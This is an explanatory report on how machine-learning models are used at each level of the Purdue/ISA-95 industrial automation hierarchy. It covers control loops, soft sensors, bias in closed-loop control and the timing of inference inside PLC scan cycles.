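# Machine learning on the levels of industrial automation, from field devices to enterprise planning

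## The automation levels and the difference between reporting and commanding

Industrial automation is the use of instruments, controllers and software to run physical processes such as refining oil, rolling steel or treating water. A large plant can have thousands of these devices, and engineers usually sort them into numbered levels. Sensors and valves are at the bottom, followed by the small computers that control them, the control room, the software that schedules production, and, at the top, the business systems that take orders and buy raw materials. This scheme is called the Purdue model, after a reference model developed at Purdue University in the 1980s, or ISA-95, after the later standard (internationally IEC 62264) that defines the levels and the information that control systems and business systems exchange.

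Machine learning programs, which get their behaviour from data instead of from rules written by an engineer, are now used on all of these levels. They differ greatly in what they can do to the plant. One model might predict when a pump will fail, while another uses the same data to set the pump's speed. A maintenance engineer can catch a wrong prediction before it causes harm, but a wrong speed can cause harm without going through that check.

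### Where the levels come from

Theodore J. Williams directed the Purdue Laboratory for Applied Industrial Control, which had described the tasks of a computer hierarchy for steel plants by 1977. Between April 1986 and May 1988 he chaired a committee that generalised the idea to any factory, under the label "computer-integrated manufacturing" (CIM). The Instrument Society of America, now the International Society of Automation (ISA), published the result as a book in October 1989, and NIST, the US standards institute, issued a shorter account by Van Haren and Williams in 1990. A consortium of Purdue and industrial companies later built a wider scheme, the Purdue Enterprise Reference Architecture (PERA), and many people now use that name for the levels too.

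The committee wanted a model that was "descriptive rather than prescriptive", in the words of the book's opening chapter, PERA's *Why a CIM Reference Model?*. The model covers only functions that somebody could express in mathematical or computer-program terms. The committee assigned the rest to people, under the heading of human innovation. Machine learning can move some of this work from people to machines while keeping it on the same automation level. For instance, a learned model can judge a weld from a photograph, a task that no engineer has managed to write out as equations.

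The NIST account gives several reasons for using a hierarchy. Levels keep each piece small and limit its authority. Each level turns a command into its own procedures or into smaller commands for the level below. Lower levels plan over shorter horizons and must respond faster, and final decisions belong at the lowest level possible because it has the freshest information. The account also distinguishes commands from information. In most such architectures, commands travel only vertically and each module has exactly one supervisor, but information may also travel sideways. A 1987 report on an experimental automated factory, from the bureau that later became NIST, has much the same rule. Control passes only between neighbouring levels, but some data should be shared across several.

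ISA-95 adopted the levels about a decade later. According to *The ISA-95 Enterprise-Control System Integration standards* by Monchinski, who has co-chaired the ISA-95 committee since 2011, the committee surveyed the existing models for linking business and control systems and found them fragmented and dated. It published the first part of its standard in 2000. The international version followed in 2003, and its second edition, IEC's *Enterprise-control system integration* (2013), defines the levels by function: the physical process itself (0), sensing and manipulating it (1), monitoring and controlling it (2), managing the work flows that yield the product (3), and the business activities of a manufacturer (4). ISA (2025) announced a new US edition in April 2025. According to ANSI, the American standards body, it still concerns the interface between Levels 3 and 4. By its own account, the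 IEC text discusses the interface between Levels 3 and 2 only briefly. So the standard that people cite most often for the levels contains rather little about how commands reach equipment.

The equipment and typical time scales look like this:

| Level | What sits there | Typical time scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Continuous |
| 1, local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which read inputs, run a program and set outputs in a fixed cycle; the field controllers of a distributed control system (DCS) | Milliseconds to seconds |
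| 2, supervisory control | Operator screens; SCADA software, which watches and commands equipment, often across many sites | Seconds to minutes |
| 3, manufacturing operations | Manufacturing execution systems (MES), which schedule, dispatch and record production; historians, the databases of past measurements | Seconds to days |
| 4, enterprise planning | Planning, purchasing and accounting systems | Days to months |

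The times for the lower three levels come from PERA's *Why Does the Enterprise Architecture Have Levels*, and those for the upper two from OPC Foundation's *ISA-95*, a reference page by an industry group that maintains a common language for plant data. PERA traces one measurement, the flow of feedwater into a boiler, through the levels. A Level 1 controller samples it several times a second to reposition a valve. The operator's screen gets a sample every five seconds, and an optimiser for the plant area uses one-minute averages. At higher levels, hourly totals go into performance calculations and monthly totals into maintenance plans. Systems that work on longer time scales also tolerate failure better. An office computer can be down for a day with little harm, but losing the link between controllers and the control room may force a shutdown.

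The table follows CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which puts sensors and actuators at Level 0 and PLCs at Level 1, but other sources number the levels differently. The OPC Foundation page numbers everything one level higher, with sensors at 1, PLCs at 2 and SCADA at 3. PERA's own website uses the CISA numbering on some pages and the OPC numbering on others. The Purdue handbook, PERA (2001), splits the field device, putting the actuator at Level 0 and the sensor's output at Level 1, on the grounds that no information is processed at Level 0. A claim about "AI at Level 2" therefore means little unless the reader knows which numbering it uses.

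A DCS is a plant-wide control system that one vendor sells as a unit. It doesn't fit neatly into one level under any numbering, and is easiest to describe as spanning Levels 1 and 2. The guidance puts it at Level 2, but only its operator stations do Level 2 work. Its field controllers, which sit in cabinets near the process, do Level 1 work. The vendor's network connects the stations to the controllers, so one screen can supervise many controllers.

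### Functions and network zones

NIST explicitly defines its levels by function and says that whether they match actual layers of hardware depends on the size and complexity of the plant. Security engineers later used the same diagram to map networks, showing which computers share a zone and where the firewalls go. CISA's version of the model comes from this later use. Its footnote credits a 2023 SANS Technology Institute blog post about controlling network access to industrial systems.

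The two uses overlap, and PERA's later writing covers both. An updated PERA page on the levels recommends dividing a plant into zones by level and by process unit, so that an intruder who breaks into one zone doesn't gain access to the rest. It places the plant firewall between process operations and plant management systems, because priorities change at that boundary. People who run office IT put confidentiality first, while those who run operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or changes physical processes, put safety first and availability second. The page also recommends a secure gateway between the office and industrial networks to control the release of data, possibly with a person checking production figures before they go up and cost figures before an optimiser uses them.

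Many network maps show that gateway as a buffer zone between Levels 3 and 4, and some label it Level 3.5. It has no counterpart in the hierarchy of functions, since nothing in it plans or controls production. Level 5 does have a functional origin in the Purdue model, where a company with several plants needs an extra level to divide orders among them. On network maps, Level 5 usually means the corporate network, and CISA merges it with Level 4.

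A learned model can run on a server in the Level 4 zone, or in a data centre on another continent, and still do a Level 2 job if its output is a target for a controller.

### A distillation column from valve to monthly plan

A distillation column shows all of this on one piece of equipment. It is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom, and vapour rises. The lighter component leaves at the top, and the heavier one collects at the bottom. More steam makes the bottom product purer, up to a point, but also increases the energy bill.

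At Level 0 a transmitter measures the steam flow and a valve throttles it. At Level 1 a controller reads the transmitter, compares the reading with a target and moves the valve so as to shrink the difference. This is feedback. The target is the setpoint. The quantity that the controller changes directly, here the valve opening, is its manipulated variable. The standard rule for choosing the change is PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative:

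u = K · ( e + (1/Ti) · ∫ e dt + Td · de/dt )

Here e is the setpoint minus the measurement, u is the change in valve opening, and K, Ti and Td are constants that an engineer tunes. Suppose the setpoint is 10 tonnes of steam an hour, the transmitter reads 9.4, K is 5 percentage points of valve opening per tonne an hour, and Ti is 30 seconds. The proportional term opens the valve by 3 percentage points at once. If the error stayed at 0.6, the integral term would add another 3 points every 30 seconds. The integral term keeps adjusting the valve until the error is gone. Without it, the loop would normally settle a little off target, because a purely proportional controller can hold the valve away from its starting position only while some error remains. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. Engineers often set it to zero on flow loops because it amplifies measurement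 noise.

The steam flow needed to reach the required purity in a column changes with the composition of the feed, so the flow setpoint has to be adjusted continually. In the textbook arrangement, called cascade control, a second controller measures a temperature inside the column, which tracks purity fairly well, and its output becomes the setpoint of the flow controller. This helps when the steam supply drops, because the flow loop corrects within seconds, before the temperature, which takes minutes to respond, has moved much. The inner flow loop has to be much faster than the outer temperature loop, or the two will work against each other.

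On this column, an optimiser at Level 2 acts as the outer loop. Every few minutes it compares the price of steam with the value of the product and writes a new flow setpoint. The handbook's block diagrams show this connection, with setpoints passing from the supervisory level to the single-loop controllers below. At Level 3, a schedule sets which grade of product the column makes on this shift, and therefore what purity the optimiser must reach. At Level 4, a plan specifies how many tonnes of each grade the plant should make this month. Together the levels work something like a long cascade, though the upper levels use orders and shift reports where the lower ones use continuous measurements.

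The PERA handbook assigns the duty it calls control enforcement to Levels 1 and 2, and its task lists for Levels 3 and 4 say that no control actions are required there, although a sentence elsewhere in the same appendix includes Level 3 in this duty. The term "enforcement" fits because, according to the handbook, one of the main benefits of computer control is making sure that nobody has left a controller on manual and that the best setpoints stay in force. A skilled operator could often do the same work, but not with the same attention over months.

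A measurement inside a feedback loop affects the process, even if it is labelled as reporting rather than commanding. A PID loop follows a bad setpoint as closely as a good one, and it cannot detect that a transmitter reads 5 per cent low. If the setpoint is 10 tonnes of steam an hour, the loop opens the valve until the reading reaches 10, when the true flow is about 10.5. The transmitter's error has then raised the flow without anyone changing the setpoint or moving the valve by hand.

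### Five grades of authority

The effect a learned model can have on the column therefore depends on where its output goes, and only partly on what it computes. This report uses five grades of authority to describe how far an output travels before a person has to act. The grades were created here to compare the automation levels and are not part of the Purdue model or ISA-95.

- Report. The model estimates that the heat exchanger under the column is fouling and puts the estimate on a screen. The column carries on as before unless somebody decides otherwise.
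- Recommendation. The model proposes a steam flow of 10.4 tonnes an hour. An operator types it in, or doesn't.
- Setpoint. The model writes 10.4 into the flow controller itself. The PID loop still moves the valve, and any range that an engineer has fixed for the setpoint still holds.
- Direct output. The model takes the PID loop's place and writes the valve opening, say 47 per cent, again and again at the speed of the loop.
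- Change to the control program. The model rewrites the logic in the controller, or its tuning constants. The new logic stays in force after the model has gone offline.

Real systems do not always fit one of these categories. A schedule, recipe or production order that software releases without a planner's approval counts as a setpoint, because it is a target for the level below. A model that only estimates a quantity is reporting, but if an engineer connects the estimate to a controller as its measurement, the model affects the valve for the same reason as the transmitter that reads low. Tuning constants alter how a controller responds rather than what it aims for, and a badly tuned loop can oscillate around a good target. This distinguishes them from setpoints, although the two could arguably be grouped together because both are numbers in a controller's memory.

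In some control rooms, a model authorized only to recommend a flow rate comes close to setting it in practice. An operator who has accepted the model's last two hundred proposals may not examine the next one, and CISA lists this kind of overreliance among the risks of AI in plants.

The grades measure how many chances a person has to stop an output before it takes effect, not how much harm it could do. A monthly plan that a manager approves can commit thousands of tonnes of feedstock, while a model with direct control of one valve may be able to move it by only two per cent. Limits, interlocks (fixed logic that blocks an action or shuts equipment down) and separate safety systems determine much of what an output can do once it arrives.

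### The uses that CISA and its partners list

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven partner agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They published it on 3 December 2025 for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It gives examples of "established and potential" AI uses at each Purdue level, without separating the two.

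At Level 0, the guidance treats field devices as a source of data that can be used to train models, mostly predictive ones, or to reveal significant deviations. At Level 1, some modern PLCs and edge controllers (small computers next to the equipment) run lightweight, pretrained models. These classify current conditions for tasks such as spotting anomalies locally, balancing loads and maintaining a known safe state. At Level 2, models analyse data from the SCADA system or DCS for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operators. The guidance classes this as quality control.

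The examples for Level 3 are predictive maintenance, in which a model uses the historian's accumulated data to forecast which equipment will need attention, and decision support, in which a model gives operators recommendations. The examples for Levels 4 and 5 are workflow optimisation, including by AI agents and large language models, and the joint analysis of OT and IT data to measure operations, detect threats and decide what to protect first. The agencies add that predictive machine learning typically belongs to Levels 0 to 3, and language models to Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

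Nearly all the examples here are reports or recommendations on the five-grade scale. The main exception is at Level 1, where balancing a load or maintaining a safe state means acting on equipment, in a cycle too short for a person to approve each step. The example with the most authority is therefore the one closest to the process, and it uses small, frozen models. Levels 4 and 5 arguably contain a second exception, since their description mentions "autonomous defense" of OT and IT systems. This presumably includes blocking traffic or isolating machines without human approval, but the guidance does not specify how far it extends into a plant.

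Security agencies picked these examples to illustrate advice, not to survey what plants use, so the absence of an optimiser that writes setpoints at Level 2 is no evidence that plants lack one. The guidance first defines AI broadly enough to include some safety systems and ladder logic, the rule-based programs that PLCs have run for decades, then narrows its scope to machine learning, language models and agents. By the broad definition, AI has been moving valves for a long time, but giving that authority to programs whose rules nobody wrote is newer.

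### Whether plants still have levels

Some engineers think the hierarchy of automation levels no longer describes real plants. Jin, Pang and colleagues (2025) note in *Cloud-Fog Automation* that companies are building networks in which equipment on any level can connect directly to equipment on any other. In their view, ISA-95 still describes how functions are logically divided, but no longer how equipment is physically laid out. Their prototype runs controllers as software on shared computers, some nearby (the "fog") and some in the cloud. Its uses include regulatory control and coordinating several robots.

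Dinh-Tuan (2025) criticises ISA-95 more harshly in *CRACI*, arguing that the standard, which predates cloud computing, has a rigid hierarchy that traps data in silos when modern analytics needs data from all levels at once. CRACI replaces the pyramid with a central store of digital twins, which are live software representations of each machine, and a message stream that any authorised service can subscribe to. Dinh-Tuan also discusses a less drastic alternative, the NAMUR Open Architecture, which leaves the core control system in place and copies its data to a separate domain for monitoring and optimisation.

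Defenders of the Purdue model can cite the CISA guidance, which calls it "still a widely accepted framework" for how OT and IT devices and networks relate. The guidance comes from agencies that talk to many operators, so it is evidence that the model is widely used, but it does not show that data in those operators' plants moves one level at a time. Monchinski answers the objection more directly, arguing that the levels were always logical boundaries and that any integration project has to begin by drawing some. Older documents support this. PERA's levels page already allowed an engineering system at Level 5 to request one-minute averages from much lower levels, and cost data to go straight down to optimisers at Levels 2 and 3. However, it called such jumps the exception, and cloud analytics has made them more common.

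Standards bodies still define automation systems in layers. In February 2026, ISA announced a new standard for SCADA systems, as reported in Control Global's *ISA publishes new SCADA systems standard* (2026). The standard has eleven layers, from field devices to the cloud, according to All About Industries' *New ISA-112 Standard SCADA Reference Architecture with 11-Layer Model for Automation*.

Much of the disagreement over the pyramid comes from treating functions and networks as the same thing. Critics are right that the pyramid no longer shows which systems can communicate in many plants, but it still describes well which decisions have to be quick and which can wait. The proposed replacements end up reproducing this division. CRACI puts low-latency monitoring and control on the shop floor and long-range analysis in the cloud, and Jin and colleagues' system moves time-critical tasks back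 towards the equipment when the network falters. Physically flattening the network, for example with a site-wide 5G system, also introduces risks because only software settings then separate one part of the plant from another. PERA warns that such settings are complex to manage and vulnerable to both mistakes and attacks.

The levels also remain useful for describing a command that skips some of them, because they show which functions it bypasses. Suppose a cloud service writes the steam-flow setpoint on the distillation column, doing the Level 2 optimiser's job from outside the plant. An operator may see the new value only after the valve has started to move. If the service writes the valve opening instead, it also bypasses the PID loop. A network delay of a few seconds, harmless to a setpoint that changes every few minutes, is then long enough to upset the steam flow. If the old optimiser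 is still running, the flow controller has two supervisors, where the Purdue committee's rule allowed one, and it will follow whichever wrote last.

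## Learned sensors in field devices

Many sensors, valves and motors now contain a small processor that can run a trained model. Some of these models turn a raw signal into a diagnosis, such as a worn bearing or a sticking valve. Other models are soft sensors, which estimate something hard to measure, such as product purity, from easier measurements, such as temperatures and flows. A soft sensor often runs on a server away from the equipment, but it does a field device's job because its output is used in place of an instrument reading.

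### Models inside sensors, drives and cameras

A vibration sensor on a pump can detect a crack in the outer ring of a bearing, because each ball makes a small knock as it rolls over the crack. With nine balls, a shaft turning 25 times a second, and balls one-fifth as wide as the circle on which their centres travel, there are 9/2 · 25 · (1 − 1/5) = 90 knocks per second. The sensor's processor converts a second of vibration into a spectrum, which shows how strong the signal is at each frequency. A classifier trained on spectra from healthy and damaged machines then labels the spectrum. A microphone can detect compressed-air leaks in much the same way. Classifying the signal inside the sensor greatly reduces radio traffic, since the label fits in one byte, while a second of raw vibration takes about 51 kilobytes at 25,600 samples a second and two bytes a sample.

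A motor drive, the power electronics that set a motor's speed, already measures the motor's current, so it can check for broken rotor bars without an extra sensor. Broken bars add weak components to the current at f(1 ± 2s), where f is the supply frequency and s is the slip, the fraction by which the rotor lags behind the rotating magnetic field. At 50 hertz and 2 per cent slip, these components appear at 48 and 52 hertz. A valve positioner, which adjusts air pressure until the valve stem reaches the commanded position, can log the pressure each movement took. More pressure for the same travel suggests friction. Fixed thresholds can detect many of these problems without machine learning. A trained classifier helps most where the normal pattern changes with load and speed, so that no single threshold fits.

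Power is often the tightest limit. Many positioners and transmitters draw their power from the same two wires that carry their signal, a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes. At 4 milliamperes and 12 volts, the whole device has 48 milliwatts. A wireless sensor has even less, since a large lithium cell holding 68 watt-hours can supply an average of only about 1.5 milliwatts if it must last five years. Its processor therefore has to sleep most of the time. Memory is the next limit. A typical microcontroller has a few hundred kilobytes of working memory, and a network with 100,000 weights, each rounded to one byte, needs 100 kilobytes for its weights alone. Engineers therefore usually train the model on a bigger computer and load it into the device as a fixed file.

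Smart cameras inspect products with a neural network trained on pictures of good and defective ones. They get several watts over their cable and can run larger models. Their main limit is time. Suppose 10,000 parts an hour pass on a belt moving at one metre a second, with a reject arm half a metre past the camera. The exposure, data transfer, network and arm's stroke must fit into 500 milliseconds. The parts are 360 milliseconds apart, so if the result is 360 milliseconds late, the arm lets the defective part through and pushes the next one off the belt.

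Published speeds often cover only the time the network takes to run, not the time needed to collect and transfer the data. *Multimodal Flotation Sensing* (Akishev, Podvalov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 studies of sensing in froth flotation, which separates minerals by floating them on air bubbles. It points out that a model whose network runs in 20 milliseconds is not a 20-millisecond sensor if it also needs a 60-second window of data and a two-second transfer.

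### How engineers build a soft sensor

Soft sensors exist because laboratory analysis is slow, and an operator may wait hours for a purity result while the column keeps producing. *Statistical Modeling Method for Efficiency Improvement of Industrial Processes* (Kim, 2014) describes the usual steps in building one: collecting operating data, removing faulty values, choosing the inputs, fitting a model, validating it, and updating it as new laboratory results arrive.

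Experienced engineers mostly choose the inputs from their knowledge of the process, with a good deal of trial and error. Automatic methods can also remove irrelevant inputs, which make the estimate worse. One such method, the lasso, fits a linear model with a penalty on the size of its coefficients. The penalty forces some coefficients to zero, which removes their inputs from the model.

The inputs have to match the laboratory samples in time. If a sample is collected between 10:00 and 10:30 at a point that the material reaches 12 minutes after leaving the vessel, the matching inputs are the averages from 9:48 to 10:18. Akishev and colleagues warn that joining the records by the nearest timestamp can produce strong correlations that are physically false. Even a careful correction is approximate, because the delay changes with the flow rate.

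For the fit itself, a survey that Kim cites found multiple linear regression to be the most common method in practice. The estimate is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the weights are

β = (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where each row of X holds the inputs for one sample and y holds the laboratory results. The formula becomes unstable when inputs move together, as thermometers on neighbouring trays of a column do. Weights of 10 and −9 may then fit the past almost as well as 0.5 and 0.5. But if the first thermometer later reads 0.1 degrees high, the estimate shifts by 1 unit in one case and by 0.05 in the other. Partial least squares avoids this by first combining the inputs into a few uncorrelated variables. Neural networks and other nonlinear models come in where a linear one is too inaccurate.

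Validation should use data from after the training period. If engineers shuffle the records before splitting them, nearly identical moments end up in both the training set and the test set, and the test error is smaller than the error will be in use. Akishev and colleagues find this problem especially serious for video, where consecutive frames barely differ.

Learned sensors can become less accurate when the plant changes. *Virtual Sensing Technology in Process Industries* (Kano and Fujiwara, 2013), drawing on a questionnaire survey, lists changes in process characteristics and operating conditions among the main practical issues. Models that give more weight to recent samples can follow a slow change, but not the sudden change after somebody replaces a catalyst or cleans a heat exchanger. For sudden changes, Kim favours "just-in-time" models, which fit a new local model for each estimate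 from the most similar past samples. A cruder option is to retrain the whole model, which *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) suggests doing daily or weekly under slow drift, or whenever the errors stay above a threshold for several windows in a row.

Sampling and retraining can take hours or days, and the old model keeps running in the meantime. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) proposes a stopgap called ROAM. It uses a language model to read shift logs and maintenance records, infers the probable type of error, and applies a bounded correction to the soft sensor's output. When the records are unclear, it shrinks the correction or returns to the original estimate.

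### A soft sensor for polypropylene

*Temporally Validated and Laboratory-Reconciled Soft Sensing of Xylene-Soluble Fraction* (Hernández-Fernández, 2026) is an example of careful validation. It describes a soft sensor for a commercial polypropylene reactor. The sensor estimates the percentage of the plastic, by weight, that stays dissolved in xylene under a standard laboratory test, which indicates how much of the plastic fails to crystallise. No instrument in the reactor measures this percentage.

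The data are 425 production records in chronological order, although the study's three subsets add up to 424. Hernández-Fernández trained the model on the first 296 records, chose its settings using the next 63, and tested it once on the last 65, after everything else was fixed. The model averages the predictions of 300 decision trees. Its inputs are twelve current process variables, such as hydrogen feed and gas composition, together with the recipe history and earlier laboratory results. Hernández-Fernández left out the product code because it could reveal the target value.

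The model explained 67 per cent of the variance in the laboratory test results using only the process variables, 84 per cent using only earlier test results, and 90 per cent using both. With both, its mean absolute error was 0.31 percentage points. Much of this sensor's accuracy therefore comes from the fact that consecutive test results tend to be similar.

The accuracy also varies between the three product families:

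| Product family | Test samples | Variance explained (R²) | Mean absolute error (percentage points) | Root-mean-square error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 50 | 0.930 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| C | 10 | −0.064 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| R | 5 | 0.350 | 1.54 | 1.99 |
| All | 65 | 0.902 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

The errors for family C are small, but its R² is negative because those products vary even less. Family R is the greater weakness, since its five samples account for about three-quarters of the total squared error. In a separate check over five successive periods, R² stayed between 0.88 and 0.96 in four periods and fell to 0.65 in the other, which Hernández-Fernández attributes to a change in the process.

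Hernández-Fernández ran the model in open loop on stored records and proposes it for monitoring between laboratory tests. The laboratory result would remain the reference for certifying the product.

### A soft sensor as a standard product

Control-system vendors have begun to sell this function ready-made. According to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), the new version of the company's CENTUM DCS went on sale on 19 November 2026 with a function named AI Estimation. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a summary written by AI agents and published without human review, describes the function as a soft sensor that estimates a concentration or a product quality in real time from temperatures, pressures and flows, and displays how much each variable contributed. AI Estimation runs on a separate station, while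 the release's AI Control function runs in the field controller.

Because the model runs separately from the controllers, a fault in it need not disturb them. This protection is weaker once a controller uses the model's estimate as its measurement, because the control loop then includes the station that runs the model and the station's network link.

### When a controller acts on the estimate

The steam transmitter that reads 5 per cent low is one case of a general rule, which also covers soft sensors. Let y be the true value of some quality, and let the soft sensor's estimate be y + b, where b is a constant bias. If the controller has integral action, the loop is stable and no valve reaches its limit, the loop comes to rest only when the estimate equals the setpoint r:

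y + b = r, and therefore y = r − b

Suppose the target for an impurity is 1.0 per cent and the soft sensor reads 0.2 percentage points low. If the estimate only appears on a screen, a column running at 1.0 per cent stays there, and the operator sees 0.8. If the controller uses the estimate, it cuts the steam until the estimate rises from 0.8 to 1.0, and the product then contains 1.2 per cent impurity. With a sensor that reads 0.2 points high, the controller would hold the impurity at 0.8 per cent and waste steam.

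The model and its error are the same in both cases, but the error is now in the product instead of on the screen, where the estimate matches the target exactly. Someone has to compare the estimate with an independent measurement to notice the error. For this sort of reason, CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training operators to check AI output against other sensors.

The usual error figures, mean absolute error and R², don't show bias because they ignore whether errors are positive or negative. A mean absolute error of 0.3 points could come from scatter that largely cancels out over a day, or from an estimate that is always 0.3 too low. Before using the estimate in a closed control loop, an engineer needs the average signed error, preferably for each product and operating mode.

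Laboratory results can slowly remove the bias. Suppose the software adds half of each discrepancy to all later estimates. The first sample shows 1.2 per cent against an estimate of 1.0, so the correction is 0.1 and the product settles at 1.1. The corrections from the next two samples bring it to 1.05 and 1.025. If the samples are eight hours apart, that takes most of a day. Correcting by the full discrepancy would be faster, but would also pass the whole of any laboratory error on to the product.

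A frozen estimate is more dangerous than a biased one. If the station stops while the estimate reads 1.05 and the controller keeps using that value, adding steam cannot remove the error, so the integral term keeps raising the steam until something else limits it. An estimate that feeds a loop therefore needs a time stamp and a validity flag, and the controller needs a rule for what to do when the flag marks the estimate as invalid.

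Feedback can also create errors that tests on stored data would not show. Hernández-Fernández warns that the correlation between hydrogen and the soluble fraction mixes real effects with differences between product families. If a controller adjusted hydrogen to bring the estimate to target, the estimate would follow the learned correlation even if the plastic's actual soluble fraction did not. *Causal feature selection framework for stable soft sensor modeling* (2026) aims to reduce this kind of problem by selecting inputs for their causal influence.

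### A camera and a reject arm

The same algebra applies to a camera that measures scratches and triggers a reject arm above a limit t. The arm moves when y + b > t, that is, when the true length y exceeds t − b. With a limit of 1.0 millimetre and a camera that reads 0.2 millimetres short, parts with scratches of up to 1.2 millimetres go to the customer. Unlike the steam valve, the arm does not change what the camera measures next, so there is no feedback and each wrong decision affects only one part.

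Many inspection networks classify parts as good or defective instead of measuring a length, and error rates are more useful for them. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 parts an hour are defective, and the camera flags 95 per cent of those and 0.5 per cent of the good ones. If the camera only reports, all 100 defective parts stay on the belt and no good parts are lost. If it controls the arm, 5 defective parts get through and about 50 good ones land in the reject bin. Connecting the arm changes the verdict from a report to a direct output on the five-grade scale.

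If dust on the camera lens raises the false-reject rate to 5 per cent, a reject arm that handles 9,900 good parts an hour throws away 495 of them. Akishev and colleagues advise checking image quality first and running the process model only on images that pass. Somebody still has to decide what the arm does with parts whose images fail, because rejecting them all wastes product and passing them all leaves them uninspected.

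### How many estimates feed a loop

Soft sensors are common, but nobody seems to have counted how many feed a controller. The survey that Kim cites found more than 400 in use in 2009 at 15 Japanese companies, in distillation and chemical reaction processes, but that count does not show how many only informed operators. Some control loops were certainly closed with soft sensors, or at least designed to be. Kim describes an inferential control system, which acts on estimates, and covers industrial applications at an ethylene plant and an acetyl plant. Chip factories use similar estimates under the name virtual metrology.

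Most recent papers do not use the model's output directly for automatic control. At a soybean-oil plant, the model in *Analytics for the Optimization of the Soybean Oil Purification Process* (2026) sends recommended process parameters every ten seconds to the operators, who decide whether to apply them. For diamond-wire saws, *Machine Learning-Based Soft Sensor for Real-Time Wire Bow Prediction* proposes reading data from the PLC and alerting operators when the wire bends abnormally. Akishev and colleagues found that most of the flotation studies they examined had tested a model on a curated dataset or on later data from one plant, and that few had documented an online signal that a plant maintained, with known delays and a fallback.

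Plants probably use learned sensors in closed-loop control more than published research suggests, since companies that do so have little reason to write papers about it. The published papers also leave out much of what an engineer would want to know before closing a loop. *Robustness Analysis of a Fast Virtual Temperature Sensor* compared recent work on virtual sensors and found that only a few papers examined robustness or how well the model generalises.

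There seems to be no public count of models inside vibration sensors, drives and positioners. Cameras with reject arms are probably the most common case of a model's estimate moving equipment directly, because many inspection lines exist only to sort.

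## Learned control in PLCs and distributed control systems

Most equipment at Level 1 needs a numerical value, such as a valve opening, updated every few seconds or faster, whereas a reject arm needs only a yes or a no. PLCs and the field controllers of a DCS calculate these values, mostly with PID loops and hand-written logic. Some learned models in these controllers only label what a machine is doing and leave the response to the ordinary program, while others calculate the output itself. The best-documented of these has controlled two valves on a distillation column in Japan since 2022.

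### Inference inside a scan cycle

A PLC runs its program in a repeating cycle called a scan. In each scan, it copies the state of its inputs into memory, runs the program from top to bottom on that copy, sends the results to its outputs, and then briefly handles communication and self-checks. Because the program works on a copy, input values can't change halfway through a calculation. But a switch that closes just after the copy is made isn't read until the next scan, so with a 10-millisecond scan the output may react almost 20 milliseconds later.

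A trained model belongs in the program step, after the inputs arrive and before the outputs leave. Running it on new inputs is called inference. A 10-millisecond cycle might divide up like this:

| Step | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Copy the inputs | 0.5 |
| Run the ordinary program | 3.5 |
| Write the outputs | 0.5 |
| Communication and self-checks | 1.5 |
| Reserve for slow scans | 2.0 |
| Left for inference | 2.0 |

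A small neural network with 24 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and 5 outputs needs 24 · 64 + 64 · 64 + 64 · 5 = 5,952 multiplications. If the PLC's processor performs 20 million multiplications per second, inference takes 0.3 milliseconds and fits easily within one scan. A network with 100,000 multiplications takes 5 milliseconds and fits only if the program spreads the work over three scans. The output then depends on inputs that are about 30 milliseconds old. This delay hardly matters for controlling the level in a tank, but it could matter for a fast motor. An image network with 300 million multiplications would take 15 seconds.

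A PLC has a watchdog, a timer that halts the program if a scan runs too long, so the engineer has to budget time for the slowest scan, not the average one. Small neural networks make this easier because they do the same number of multiplications whatever the inputs are. MPC, the forecasting method common at Level 2, is harder to budget for because it solves an optimisation problem in every cycle, and some situations need more iterations than others. The survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error, does most of its computation beforehand, so the trained controller needs very little while it runs.

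### In the controller, beside it or across a network

Running the model in the PLC's own runtime gives the shortest and most predictable delay. Beckhoff's TwinCAT software, for instance, can load a trained network into the same real-time environment as the PLC program. The model then shares a processor with control logic that must always finish on time. Replacing the model also changes the controller's software, and many plants have a formal procedure for such changes.

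An accelerator module adds a processor next to the PLC. In the late 2010s Siemens introduced the TM NPU, a module with a neural-network chip for its S7-1500 controllers, and Rockwell introduced LogixAI, which analysed controller data on a computer module in the same rack. If such a chip does 100 billion multiplications a second, the image network from the example takes 3 milliseconds instead of 15 seconds. Sending the chip a one-megabyte picture over a gigabit link takes another 8 milliseconds. The result arrives a scan or two later, and the PLC program reads it like any other input.

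An edge computer can run even larger models, and engineers can update it without touching the PLC, but its response time varies. A reply might usually arrive within 30 milliseconds but occasionally take half a second because an ordinary operating system or a busy network has delayed it. The PLC program therefore has to detect late or missing replies, commonly by checking a counter that the edge computer increments with every reply. If the counter stops for, say, 200 milliseconds, the program falls back to a PID loop or a fixed value.

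A device called "edge" can sit inside the control loop. The e-RT3 Plus, which Yokogawa (2023) calls an edge controller, can run a learned controller with a cycle as short as 10 milliseconds, the same as in the table. According to Yokogawa's *AI Control Learning Service*, one unit can handle several loops.

### Models that label and models that set outputs

Suppose a press stamps metal parts 30 times a minute, and a small network in its PLC labels the force curve of each stroke as normal or abnormal. An engineer adds an ordinary line of logic that stops the press after three strokes in a row are labelled abnormal. The network's errors can then only stop the press needlessly or fail to stop it. If the network mislabelled 1 per cent of good strokes at random, three in a row would occur about once in a million strokes, or about once every three weeks of continuous running. Real errors tend to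 come in runs, though. A new batch of steel could make every stroke look abnormal, and the press would stop within six seconds.

When a model sets outputs directly, any value it produces for a valve goes to that valve unless a separate limit blocks it. The valve's movement then changes the measurements the model receives next.

A learned controller is also much harder to test than a classifier, because its actions change the process. An engineer can check a classifier on last year's records, since its labels don't affect the force curve. But if the operator opened a valve by 2 per cent last March and the model would have opened it by 5, the records can't show what the temperature would have done afterwards. Old data can show that the model's choice looks odd, but only a simulator or the plant itself can show its effect.

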